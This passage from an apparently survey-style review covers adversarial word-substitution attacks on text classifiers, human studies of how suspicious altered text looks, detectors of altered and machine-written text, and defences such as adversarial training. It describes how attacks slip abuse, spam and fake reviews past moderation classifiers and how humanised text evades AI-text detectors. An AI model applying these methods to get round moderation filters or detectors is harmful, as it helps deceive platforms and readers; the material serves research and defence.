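| The patient started warfarin in May after a clot in her leg. | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
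| The patient start warfarin in March after a clot in her leg. | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| They put the poor woman on warfarin in March after she got a clot in her leg. | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| The patient started warfarin in March after a clot in her leg. After a clot in her leg, she started warfarin in March. | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The first version is fluent but false, and no reader could tell that it is false without seeing the original. A synonym attack could easily produce it, because the names of months have similar vectors. The second passes the last two tests because doctors write notes in a hurry and often make such slips. The same error would stand out more in a published article. Morris and colleagues similarly note that a sentence might escape suspicion in a young child's homework but not in an academic paper.

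### What automatic measures miss

*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains that attacks rely on automatic measures because asking people to judge every altered text is slow and expensive. An attack may check thousands of texts during its search, too many for a panel of readers to judge.

Attacks use the similarity of sentence embeddings as a proxy for preserved meaning. Morris and colleagues report that the Universal Sentence Encoder's scores correlate at 0.782 with human judgements on a standard test. But that test includes pairs of sentences with little in common, which are easy to tell from pairs that mean the same, whereas an attack produces pairs that share nearly all their words. In one film review, TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable". The new wording is more favourable to the film,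 and the classifier went from 84 percent confidence in "negative" to 99.8 percent in "positive".

Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted replacements more often when the similarity score was higher. Yet BAE received the worst ratings for meaning despite its high minimum score.

Perplexity is a proxy for fluency, but it averages over the whole text, so one absurd word may barely raise it in a long text. Suppose a language model gives an ordinary word a probability of 1 in 100 and its absurd replacement 1 in a million, with the other words' probabilities unchanged. The swap raises the perplexity of a 20-word text by 58 percent, but that of a 100-word text by only 10 percent. Perplexity also doesn't measure truth, since "May" is about as predictable as "March" in the clinical note.

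The perplexity score also depends on the language model's training data. Chen and colleagues tested an attack that inserts spaces and typing errors into words. It damaged the grammar more severely than other attacks, but its texts got better perplexity scores. The researchers suspect that the language model was trained on a lot of informal writing from social media. Conversely, a general model can give specialist text a worse score for using a correct but rare technical term.

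Grammar checkers catch some of the errors these attacks introduce. LanguageTool reported more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50 percent of TextFooler's texts and 32 percent of those from the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. Some were errors that people hardly ever make, such as wrong verb forms after words like "can't" ("i can't compares"), which appeared 25 times in the originals and 328 times in the altered texts. But the checker also misses many errors. When Dyrmishi and colleagues ran it on the texts from their own study, it found errors in 17.7 percent, while readers who saw both versions thought the attack had added errors in 40.6 percent.

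Researchers have no established measure of how suspicious an altered text seems to readers. Some studies use scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that the original and altered texts share. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, compared these scores with human ratings of suspicion and found correlations of about −0.06, so overlap explains less than half a percent of the variation in the ratings. They then trained a model to predict the ratings directly. In a small experiment, adding its predictions to an attack produced texts that were less likely to look computer-generated.

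An attack's search makes all these measures less reliable than they are on ordinary text. If a similarity check approves 2 percent of bad sentences and an attack tries 500 of them, about ten will pass, and the attack can use any of those that fools the classifier. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore proposes evaluating such checks by running attacks against them, as one would with a classifier.

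### What readers notice

Jin and colleagues claimed that their TextFooler attack preserves meaning, grammar and the label a human would give. Morris and colleagues tested such claims for TextFooler and the genetic attack. They took 100 successful examples from each combination of attack and dataset and had ten crowd workers judge each one. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning.

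The average rating was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, both below 4 ("agree"). The workers often disagreed, and on average only about five of the ten picked the most common answer. Morris and colleagues avoided asking whether the texts were "similar", because people tend to call two texts similar if they share most of their words.

They also tested whether readers would suspect the changes. Workers saw one-sentence film reviews, half of them originals and half altered by TextFooler, and judged whether each was real or computer-altered. The workers were right 69.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They flagged 57 percent of the altered reviews and 19 percent of the originals as altered.

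Morris and colleagues chose their stricter limits for TextFooler by having workers rate pairs of words, and then texts produced at five levels of sentence similarity. They looked for the point where the average answer was roughly "agree". The stricter limits sharply cut the attack's success rate and also made its texts harder to spot, with workers' accuracy at telling altered reviews from real ones falling to 58.8 percent.

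The few successes that remained are better evidence of a real weakness. In one, changing a film's "clever bits" to "clever traits" changed the label from negative to positive. The classifier had been only 61 percent confident in the original label, though, so a small drop in confidence was enough to change it.

People can be less willing to accept a synonym when they see the text around it. Hauser and colleagues had workers rate how well replacements preserved meaning, with 7 as the highest score. PWWS's replacements averaged 3.83 when workers saw only the original word and its replacement. Other PWWS replacements, shown with about five words of context on either side, averaged 2.70. For TextFooler, the averages were 3.88 and 3.47. PWWS takes its synonyms from a dictionary, and they often look right on their own but don't fit the sense the writer meant.

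The replacement words are also often rare, which makes them less natural for the genre. In news stories, the words TextFooler removed appeared a median of 736 times in the classifier's training data, while the words it inserted appeared a median of 18 times.

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a larger study, with 378 participants and nine attacks on classifiers of film and service reviews. About half the participants came from a paid survey platform and the rest from LinkedIn and university networks. In the first part, each person read five altered and five original texts of up to 50 words. They labelled each text as positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they saw altered texts beside the originals. The results for all nine attacks, and for five of them separately, were:

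| Attack | Readers gave the correct label | Readers suspected a computer | Readers found added grammar errors | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original texts) | 88.8% | 21.4% | – | – |
| Genetic (a faster version) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 34.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 48.0% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 55.4% | 2.07 |
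| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 29.0% | 1.70 |
| All nine | 71.9% | 60.3% | 40.6% | 2.11 |

BAE's texts raised less suspicion and had fewer added errors than most, but readers labelled them correctly only slightly more often than chance. BAE chooses words that fit the surrounding text, so its changes tend to read fluently but alter the meaning. With TextFooler, most readers could still tell whether the review was favourable, but they also suspected that a computer had altered it.

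Readers disagreed with the correct label for 28 percent of the altered texts and 11 percent of the originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues take the 28 percent to show that the changes altered people's understanding, but the attacks probably account for only about 17 points of it. The sample included heavily altered texts, with up to 40 percent of the words changed, about as often as lightly altered ones, although a given attack may seldom change that many words. More changes made the texts more suspicious and less clear, but did not affect how often readers gave the correct label.

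Readers suspected 87 percent of the altered texts that they rated least clear and 26 percent of those that they rated clearest, which is not far above the rate for originals. When they suspected a text, they correctly identified 45 percent of the words that the attack had changed. People with a professional command of English were best at spotting altered texts, scoring 65 percent, while native speakers and people with limited English both scored below 58 percent.

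Dyrmishi and colleagues also report that texts with grammar errors raised less suspicion than texts without them, but they may have misread the answers. The question was whether a text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors, but they appear to have counted "yes" as meaning that it had some. If so, readers suspected 45 percent of the texts they thought grammatically correct and 73 percent of those they thought incorrect, as one would expect.

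The same mix-up would explain two other odd results. The CLARE attack had the most errors when readers saw its texts alone, but the fewest added errors when they also saw the originals. BERT-Attack had the reverse. Readers also seemed to find fewer errors in texts with more changes. The mix-up would not affect the table's figures for added errors, which come from a separate question.

### Why the studies disagree about suspicion

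Tonni and colleagues doubted that suspicion is simply yes-or-no, so they had crowd workers rate one-sentence film reviews on a scale from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the review without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Across 3,715 ratings, the originals averaged 2.05 and the altered reviews 2.42. Reviews altered by TextFooler averaged 2.24, not significantly different from the originals, and those altered by BAE averaged 2.68.

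The three studies can be compared on the one attack they all tested, TextFooler:

| Study and standard | Altered texts suspected | Originals suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, "computer-altered" | 57% | 19% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues, "computer-altered" | 62% | 21% |
| Tonni and colleagues, rating of 4 or 5 | 21% | 17% |
| Tonni and colleagues, rating of 2 or more | 65% | 61% |

The choice of cut-off doesn't explain why Tonni and colleagues found a smaller gap between altered and original texts than the other two studies did. They note that counting every rating above 1 as suspicion brings their overall result for altered texts close to that of Dyrmishi and colleagues. But it also counts 61 percent of the originals as suspicious. At either cut-off, readers suspected TextFooler's texts only about four percentage points more often than untouched reviews, compared with about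 40 in the other studies.

The way readers approached the task may explain part of it. Dyrmishi and colleagues had people think about grammar and clarity before judging whether a computer had altered the text, which may have drawn their attention to its faults. That can't explain the result of Morris and colleagues, who asked workers only whether the text was real. Tonni and colleagues ranked BAE as more suspicious than TextFooler, the reverse of what Dyrmishi and colleagues found, and could not say why.

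Readers' expectations also affect their ratings. In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues told workers that most of the reviews were altered, and the average rating rose to 2.64 for altered reviews and 2.42 for originals. The warned workers were therefore about as suspicious of original reviews as unwarned workers were of altered ones.

People also differ in their judgements. Three workers rated each of 315 reviews, and all three agreed on only 43. These studies can show whether one attack tends to look stranger than another to the same group of readers, but not how often people in general would notice altered text.

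### Does an attack have to go unnoticed?

Hauser and colleagues argue that most reported successes should not count because so few preserve the meaning of the original text. They conclude that the attacks work mainly by feeding the classifier poor data. They consider a 10 to 20 percent success rate with valid examples and a careful analysis more valuable than an 80 to 90 percent rate with nonsensical examples.

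How many of an attack's successes count depends on what the altered text has to preserve. Hauser and colleagues require every replacement to keep the meaning, so they accept only about 4 percent of TextFooler's successes. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked only whether readers gave the correct label, and on that measure TextFooler's texts did not differ significantly from the originals. Both results can be right, because replacing "emaciated" with "lanky" in a negative film review loses some of the meaning but leaves the review negative, and a classifier that labels it favourable has made a mistake.

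Chen and colleagues object to the requirement that changes be hard to notice. Someone who posts abuse online wants to get past the filter and have readers understand the insult, and doesn't care whether readers notice odd spelling. In their example, a crude post about a toaster, PWWS changed "toaster" to "wassailer" and "place" to "topographic", which destroyed the joke. Their example of a real attack only split up a swear word and added "peace" three times at the end.

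"Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?" ranks an attacker's goals, putting fooling the classifier, keeping the malicious meaning and using few queries ahead of small changes and good writing. To test the ranking, the researchers wrote a simple attack called ROCKET, which uses spelling tricks and distracting words and needs no language model. They ran it and several older attacks against BERT, giving each attack only the classifier's labels. Human judges scored from 0 to 2 how well the malicious meaning survived.

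| Attack | Success, hateful tweets | Queries | Meaning kept, toxic posts | Meaning kept, fake reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 | 1.71 |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 107 | 0.94 | 1.27 |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 | 1.78 |

BERT-Attack changed the label of more than half the tweets, but the scores suggest that little of the abuse usually survived. This supports the critics' view that the success rates are too high once meaning is taken into account, and Chen and colleagues say so themselves. Both sides count a change that loses the message as a failure, but they disagree about whether an attack also fails when the message survives and the reader notices the change.

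The answer depends on the use. For online abuse, Chen and colleagues' position is more convincing, because an insult can still hurt when the alterations are visible. Synonym substitution is poorly suited to abuse, since a milder word may remove the offence. TextFooler kept the meaning of fake reviews almost as well as ROCKET, probably because a review can praise a product in many ways.

But fake reviews and phishing emails have to look genuine to readers. Tonni and colleagues point out that shoppers may dismiss a review that looks computer-altered, and that people learn in security training to look for errors in emails. Chen and colleagues accept that fluent spam and fake news get a better response, but would still give up some fluency to make the attack more likely to succeed. This is reasonable for a spammer who needs only a few replies from thousands of messages, but less so for someone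 who sends one carefully written email to a company's accountant.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, getting past the filter was harder than convincing the reader. No attack succeeded on more than 6.5 percent of messages in either of two spam datasets, and most succeeded on less than 1 percent. The tests covered only one type of classifier, so other filters may be easier to fool.

Attacks on false-news classifiers need a stricter test of whether the text keeps its meaning than attacks on abuse classifiers do, because a small edit can make a false claim true. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* describes tests of attacks on four misinformation tasks, in a setting meant to resemble content moderation, and reports that meaning-preserving changes can mislead the classifiers. But the attacks score replacements by their similarity to the original wording, which can't rule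 out edits that make a false claim true.

Someone testing a classifier's robustness, with no attacker in mind, needs the altered text to keep its correct label but doesn't need it to fool a reader. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* similarly says that practical attacks should be unnoticeable, grammatical and faithful to the original meaning, but that texts with obvious errors are acceptable for making a model more robust. Chen and colleagues likewise consider well-made synonym substitutions useful for testing models, even if real attackers seldom use them.

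Scientific text needs the strictest standard, because its readers know the subject and its author is responsible for every claim. A crowd worker may accept "explicit" in place of "implicit" where a specialist would see a mistake. The complaints about inconsistent abstracts in the study by Hsieh and colleagues suggest that an author can avoid suspicion and still make a bad impression on the reviewer.

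Ratings from the general public also don't show what specialists would accept. The biomedical experts in Mondal's study could judge whether a sentence still described a drug's harmful effect, which most crowd workers could not do. But specialists who see only the altered text can't catch every false statement. For example, a cardiologist would have no reason to doubt a false statement that a patient started warfarin in May.

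## Detecting altered and generated text, and the effect of manual editing

A flag on a text can mean that someone replaced words in it to mislead a classifier, that a language model wrote it, or that a reader suspects manipulation. A text can be positive on any one of these and negative on the other two:

| Text | Words replaced to mislead a classifier | Machine-written | Reader suspects manipulation |
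|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile film review in which an attacker changed "terrible" to "horrific" | Yes | No | Probably not |
| A product description that a shop had a language model write | No | Yes | Probably not |
| An honest review with odd word choices by someone writing in a second language | No | No | Quite possibly |

In two of the studies described above, readers suspected about a fifth of the unaltered film reviews. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews in which buyers say a machine wrote the book, and treats this accusation separately from the question of who actually wrote it. Some of these buyers may recognise machine writing, while others may dislike the style.

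Machine-written text in a conference paper isn't good evidence of an attack either, because many conferences let authors improve their prose with a language model.

### Finding replaced words

Synonym attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* measured the difference by counting words in the classifier's training data. When PWWS attacked full-length film reviews, a typical replaced word occurred about 1,000 times in that data and its replacement about 80 times (both figures are geometric means). The study's detector, FGWS, reverses the process:

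1. It picks out the words in a text that are rarer than a set limit.
2. It swaps each one for the most common of its GloVe neighbours and WordNet synonyms, provided that word is more common than the one in the text.
3. It runs the classifier on both versions, and flags the text if confidence in the original label falls by more than a set amount.

In one example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", which the classifier labeled negative with 56.3 percent confidence. After FGWS restored "smart" and "sweet", the classifier labeled the review positive with 99.9 percent confidence.

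In attacks on RoBERTa, a stronger variant of BERT, FGWS caught 76.4 percent of the long reviews altered by PWWS and 81.5 percent of those altered by the genetic attack, but it also flagged 9.3 percent of unaltered reviews. On single sentences, it caught 65.6 and 57.0 percent, respectively, and flagged 11.4 percent of unaltered sentences. An attacker could respond by using only synonyms as common as the original words. When the researchers imposed this limit, the attacks had fewer synonyms to choose from and performed substantially worse. The study does not establish how well FGWS would catch the attacks that still succeeded.

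Words can also be common and still not fit their context. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, look for these with ELECTRA, a language model whose training closely resembles the detector's task. During that training, one network replaces about 15 percent of the words in a text with plausible alternatives, and a second network learns to spot which ones changed. RTD-Guard uses the second network without further training:

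1. ELECTRA estimates, for each word or part of a word, the probability that it is a replacement.
2. RTD-Guard masks the five most suspicious.
3. It queries the classifier with the original text and the masked one, and calculates

S = (confidence in the original label before masking − confidence in that label after masking)²

4. It flags the text if S exceeds a threshold. The default is 0.09, equivalent to a change in confidence of 0.3.

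One news story reported that phishing emails had targeted a police force's "fraud squad chief". An attack replaced the phrase with "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier's label changed from science and technology to world news, with a confidence of 0.54. After RTD-Guard masked most of the new phrase, the classifier gave science and technology a confidence of 0.96. That leaves at most 0.04 for world news, so S is at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

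Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on attacks against BERT, using news stories, film reviews and Yelp reviews. The table gives the share of altered texts detected at a false-positive rate of 10 percent. The perplexity detector flags texts whose words the language model GPT-2 predicts poorly.

| Texts | Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | Stricter TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | RTD-Guard | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% |
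| News stories | FGWS | 82.4% | 91.0% | 65.0% | 64.1% |
| News stories | Perplexity | 69.5% | 66.2% | 23.0% | 31.4% |
| Film reviews | RTD-Guard | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| Film reviews | FGWS | 84.6% | 88.2% | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| Film reviews | Perplexity | 43.9% | 33.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% |
| Yelp reviews | RTD-Guard | 99.1% | 97.6% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Yelp reviews | FGWS | 84.7% | 88.9% | 62.4% | 79.7% |
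| Yelp reviews | Perplexity | 39.8% | 37.6% | 17.8% | 13.9% |

FGWS did worst against BAE and the stricter TextFooler, probably because these attacks substitute rare words less often. RTD-Guard also matched or beat four other detectors in 11 of the 12 comparisons, even though three of those detectors had access to the classifier's internals.

One of the four masks the words that matter most to the classifier. In an unaltered review these are words such as "wonderful", so masking several of them changes the classifier's confidence and causes a false alarm. The words in unaltered text that ELECTRA rates as most likely to be replacements are usually names and rare terms, which have little effect on the classification. This may be less true of technical text, which Zhu and colleagues did not test, because a rare term there can be the main clue to the topic.

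Zhu and colleagues also used only word-level attacks, none designed to evade the detector. They excluded attacks that rewrite sentences, arguing that these seldom succeed and preserve meaning poorly. That argument is weaker now that large language models can reword whole passages, and a fluent rewrite may contain no word that looks out of place.

### Finding machine-written text

A detector of machine writing has no original words to restore. Many such detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, instead measure how much the earlier part of a text helps to predict each word. Their detector, CPD, calculates the probability of a word x twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only the last token (a word or part of a word):

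gain(x) = log p_full(x) − log p_short(x)

It then subtracts the gain that the model expected at that point:

deviation(x) = gain(x) − Σᵥ p_full(v) × gain(v)

Suppose only "enclave" and "room" can follow "secure". Given only the word "secure", the model assigns them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Given the whole passage, which is about processors, it assigns each 0.5. The gains are 1.61 for "enclave" and −0.59 for "room", so the expected gain is 0.51. If the text has "enclave", the deviation is 1.10, and if it has "room", the deviation is −1.10. CPD adds up the deviations and divides the total by the spread expected under the model's probabilities. A high score suggests machine-written text, which tends to use words that the earlier text has made more likely.

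At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, CPD detected between 65.6 and 93.0 percent of the machine-written texts in three English collections, averaging 79.6 percent. The best of the seven other detectors averaged 46.9 percent. These figures use the best threshold for each collection, which a user would not know in advance for new texts. A threshold that Tang and colleagues had set for a 5 percent false-positive rate on English text wrongly flagged 11.8 percent of human-written Spanish texts.

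The best current detectors have much lower error rates on clear cases. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, compared Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, with general-purpose language models given only a text and a request to judge who wrote it. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each detected 97 percent of fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram flagged none and Gemini one. One author works for Pangram, though the tests used public collections of texts. Errors may be more common on newer writing, since Gemini flagged 0.5 percent of 812 recent news articles that Pangram classified as human, but nobody could independently check who wrote them.

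Human text that a model has edited is harder to classify than fully generated text, partly because researchers disagree on the right label. In a smaller sample, Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, recognised 96.5 percent of fully generated texts but only 81.2 percent of human texts that a model had reworded or corrected. The benchmark counts these edited texts as machine prose however light the edit, and in one of its sources the lightest edits changed a median of 2 percent of the words. Pangram's makers call a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, so Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on these texts.

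A detector can distinguish one pair of text types well and another poorly. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), one simple statistical classifier separated machine-edited text from machine-generated text with 93.2 percent accuracy, but from purely human text with only 69.8 percent. The better version of EditLens, a detector of machine editing, scored 77.6 percent on the first task and 93.1 percent on the second.

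### Experienced readers and disguised text

Most people can't recognise machine writing. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants rated machine-written and human-written news about equally likely to have been written by a machine. Teaching experience doesn't guarantee better results. In a study covered by the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57 percent of machine-written academic excerpts and 64 percent of human-written ones.

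Regularly using language models for writing seems to make people much better at detecting generated text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) reports a study in which nine people were paid to judge magazine and newspaper articles. The four who seldom or never used the models for writing detected 56.7 percent of the machine-written articles but also flagged about half of the human-written ones. The five who often did detected 92.7 percent and wrongly flagged 3 to 4 percent of the human-written articles.

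The five experienced judges then assessed articles that software had paraphrased or "humanised", meaning reworded to seem less machine-written. Each column below covers 30 machine-written and 30 human-written articles. False-positive rates are in brackets.

| Judge | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experienced readers | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 96.7% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
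| Pangram | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 90.0% (6.7%) |
| GPTZero | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 76.7% (0%) | 46.7% (3.3%) |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% (0%) | 56.7% (3.3%) | 86.7% (0%) | 23.3% (3.3%) |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge | 100% (10%) | 100% (6.7%) | 56.7% (3.3%) | 6.7% (3.3%) |

By majority vote, the five readers identified all 30 humanised articles, but with so small a sample their true detection rate could be as low as 88 percent. Individual results varied widely. One reader found none of the humanised articles, and another wrongly flagged 23 percent of the human articles in that batch. A conference or newspaper that relied on a single experienced reader could therefore do far worse than the majority vote.

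The same signs may not identify text from newer models, since o1-pro dates from 2024. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) provides a little more recent evidence. One informed reader judged 120 research-article introductions, half of them written by a version of Claude. The reader was right about 108, missing six of the machine-written introductions and wrongly flagging six of the human ones. Instructions to follow the usual structure of an introduction made the machine's text easier to recognise, and the reader caught all 30 introductions written with them, compared with 24 of the 30 written without.

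Automatic detectors can also do much worse on humanised text than they did in the study by Russell and colleagues. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on scientific abstracts. Once machine-written rewrites had been humanised, the detectors still flagged fewer than 4 percent of them. Abstracts are shorter than articles, and the two studies disguised the text in different ways. Either difference could explain the gap.

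Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of human abstracts that a model had only lightly edited, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent. Neither flagged any of the unedited abstracts from 2013 to 2015. In this test, an honest author who had a model tidy the prose was far more likely to be flagged than someone who disguised a full rewrite.

### What polishing can change

Eisenhofer and colleagues assume that real attackers would polish generated sentences, and they say that an attacker can always rewrite a paper by hand to lower the chance of detection. They tested neither claim, and their study of 21 readers did not compare polished papers with unpolished ones.

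Human editing can make machine-written text harder to detect, but ordinary revision often isn't enough. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited abstracts that a language model had written. The detector Pangram no longer classed the edited abstract as machine-written in 18 percent of cases when the editors did not know where it came from, and in 23 percent when they did. The difference between these groups could be chance, but heavily edited abstracts were clearly more likely to change label. The editors were trying to improve the abstracts and had no particular reason to avoid a detector, so a determined attacker might do better.

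*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites an earlier study of 6,500 machine-written texts in which edits by experts also made detection less likely. The detector in *MixDetect* (2026) estimates word by word how much a model has contributed to a text. Its scores fall when people edit machine-written text but barely change when people edit human text. Tang and colleagues also tested machine drafts that people had rewritten. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, CPD still detected 69 percent of these drafts and Fast-DetectGPT detected 80 percent.

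Warning people about detection may change how they write, but the evidence is weak. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and told about half of them that software would scan the result for machine writing. Judges who compared pieces in pairs chose the warned writer's piece as the human one 54 percent of the time. Tabach found no difference between the groups in measures of vocabulary, sentence structure or overlap with the chatbot's text. The statistical test treats the 1,999 comparisons as independent, but they involve only 21 writers, so a few unusually good or bad pieces could account for the result.

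An altered paper may need little manual editing to get past a detector of machine-generated text, because so little of the paper is generated. Ten required words fit into a few sentences of a paper of more than 7,000 words, and short passages are hard to classify. When Tang and colleagues gave CPD only the first 64 tokens of each text, it detected 39.9 percent of the machine-written ones, compared with 80.1 percent when it had 256.

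When polishing the text, an editor can fix the grammar, vary the sentences and cut repetition, but has less freedom to change the words that move the classifier. If too many of those words disappear, the assignment software will return to its earlier ranking. Their combined effect is what matters, so the editor may replace one useful word with another or keep only its stem. A reader may no longer see anything wrong with the result, but those words still have an unusual influence on the ranking.

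Conference software could test for that influence by leaving out one paragraph or group of references at a time and recalculating the ranking of reviewers. If removing three sentences from the discussion moved a reviewer from fourth place to ninth, someone could examine those sentences.

This test would also raise false alarms. An honest paper may explain its link to a second field in a single paragraph, and removing that paragraph should change the ranking of reviewers. Reviewers with nearly equal scores can also swap places after any small edit. An attacker could evade the test by spreading the useful words through the paper so that no single passage mattered much. Eisenhofer and colleagues did not try such a test, so its error rates are unknown.

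### Tortured phrases

Some published papers contain synonym replacements that nobody seems to have corrected, such as "arbitrary timberland" for "random forest", a machine-learning method. Guillaume Cabanac and colleagues named these "tortured phrases" in *Tortured phrases* (2021), after finding them mainly in computer science. They typically come from paraphrasing software that people use to get copied text past plagiarism checks. These checks look for matching text, so almost any change of wording may help, and the software changes even technical terms, which are fixed expressions. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) points out that people writing in a second language seldom make this kind of mistake, because they usually know the terms of their own field.

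Cabanac and colleagues built the main tool for finding such papers, the Problematic Paper Screener. It searches the literature for known tortured phrases. People then have to check the papers it finds, because an article about tortured phrases will quote several of them and come up in the search. *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) reports that by February 2025 the screener had a list of 6,545 phrases and had found them in 18,582 documents.

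A list only covers phrases that have already been reported. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) looked for new ones by using a language model to flag terms that were improbable in their context. The best version found 87 percent of the tortured phrases, but only 61 percent of the phrases it flagged were tortured, so experts still had to check them.

Milder replacements can escape both methods. Some articles on survey research changed "computer-assisted telephone interviewing" to "computer-assisted phone interviewing" but kept the abbreviation CATI. "Phone" is a good synonym, and only the leftover T suggests that a person or program changed the wording. Synonyms from a specialist embedding would often be similarly mild, so the number of tortured phrases in the literature is a poor guide to how many careful replacements it contains.

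### How many flags are correct

Even an accurate detector can produce many wrong accusations if manipulation is rare. Let p be the share of texts that are manipulated, t the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of honest texts that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose 2 percent of 10,000 texts are manipulated, and a detector catches 90 percent of them with false alarms on 1 percent of the rest. It flags 180 of the 200 manipulated texts and 98 of the other 9,800, so only 180 of its 278 flags, about 65 percent, are correct. Raising that share to 95 percent would require cutting the false-alarm rate to about 0.1 percent.

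In the tests above, RTD-Guard caught 98 percent of the manipulated texts and falsely flagged 10 percent of the others. At those rates, if 200 of 10,000 texts were manipulated, it would flag 196 manipulated texts and 980 unmanipulated ones, so about one flag in six would be correct. Such a detector could still be useful for choosing which texts to examine, but a flag would be weak grounds for rejecting a text. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but Zhu and colleagues don't report how many attacks the detector would then miss.

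A second check by people can remove most of the false accusations. Suppose that people examine the 278 texts from the earlier example and confirm 90 percent of the manipulated ones, but also wrongly confirm 10 percent of the honest ones. They would confirm 162 manipulated texts and about ten honest ones, so 94 percent of the final accusations would be correct. However, the two checks together would catch only 81 percent of the manipulated texts, compared with 90 percent for the program alone. The calculation also assumes that people don't make the same mistakes as the program, which is doubtful if both react to odd wording.

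A low error rate is less useful if the detector identifies machine writing rather than manipulation. Suppose all 200 manipulated papers contain machine-written passages, but so do 1,000 papers that follow the conference's rules. A perfect detector of machine writing would flag all 1,200, and only 17 percent of the flagged papers would be manipulated.

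## Making classifiers robust to changed and added words

A detector can only flag a text as suspicious, and some of the texts it flags are not attacks. A defender can also change the classifier itself so that it gives an altered text the same label as the original, which makes detecting the alteration less important.

### Training on attacked texts

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the classifier while training it and adds the altered texts to the training data with their correct labels. Lowd and Meek did this by retraining spam filters on attacked messages. With neural classifiers, the main obstacle is the computation required, because an attack may need hundreds of queries per text.

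Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, built a faster attack, A2T, for adversarial training. It ranks all the words in a text with one gradient calculation and checks sentence similarity with a smaller model than TextFooler uses. A2T took about 100 minutes to attack 1,000 full-length film reviews, compared with 288 for TextFooler. Yoo and Qi trained BERT on the original texts for one pass, then for three more passes on the originals plus fresh adversarial examples, which numbered 20 percent as many as the originals. Adding a larger share did not make BERT more robust.

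The table gives the success rates of new attacks on BERT before and after this training.

| Attack | Film reviews, full length | Film reviews, one sentence | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% |
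| Particle swarm | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% |

The defense lengthened training but slightly raised accuracy on unaltered text in all three datasets. It protected well against A2T itself but unevenly against other attacks, three of which succeeded almost as often as before on single sentences.

Yoo and Qi also gave the retrained model full-length reviews that TextFooler had already altered to fool ordinary BERT. The model labelled 94 percent of them correctly, but TextFooler still succeeded 66 percent of the time when it could attack the retrained model directly. Testing a defence on adversarial examples made for another model can therefore make it look far stronger than it is, because a real attacker can search for new examples that fool the defended model.

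The quality of the added examples matters too. When BERT rather than counter-fitted GloVe supplied the replacement words, ordinary accuracy on full-length film reviews fell from 94.0 to 93.1 percent. BERT's suggestions often change the meaning, so some of the added texts probably had the wrong label.

### Giving synonyms a shared code

Wang and colleagues leave the classifier's design alone and put an encoder in front of it. The encoder replaces every word in a group of synonyms with the same word, so "horrific" might reach the classifier as "terrible". To build the groups, a program goes through the dictionary from the most frequent word to the rarest:

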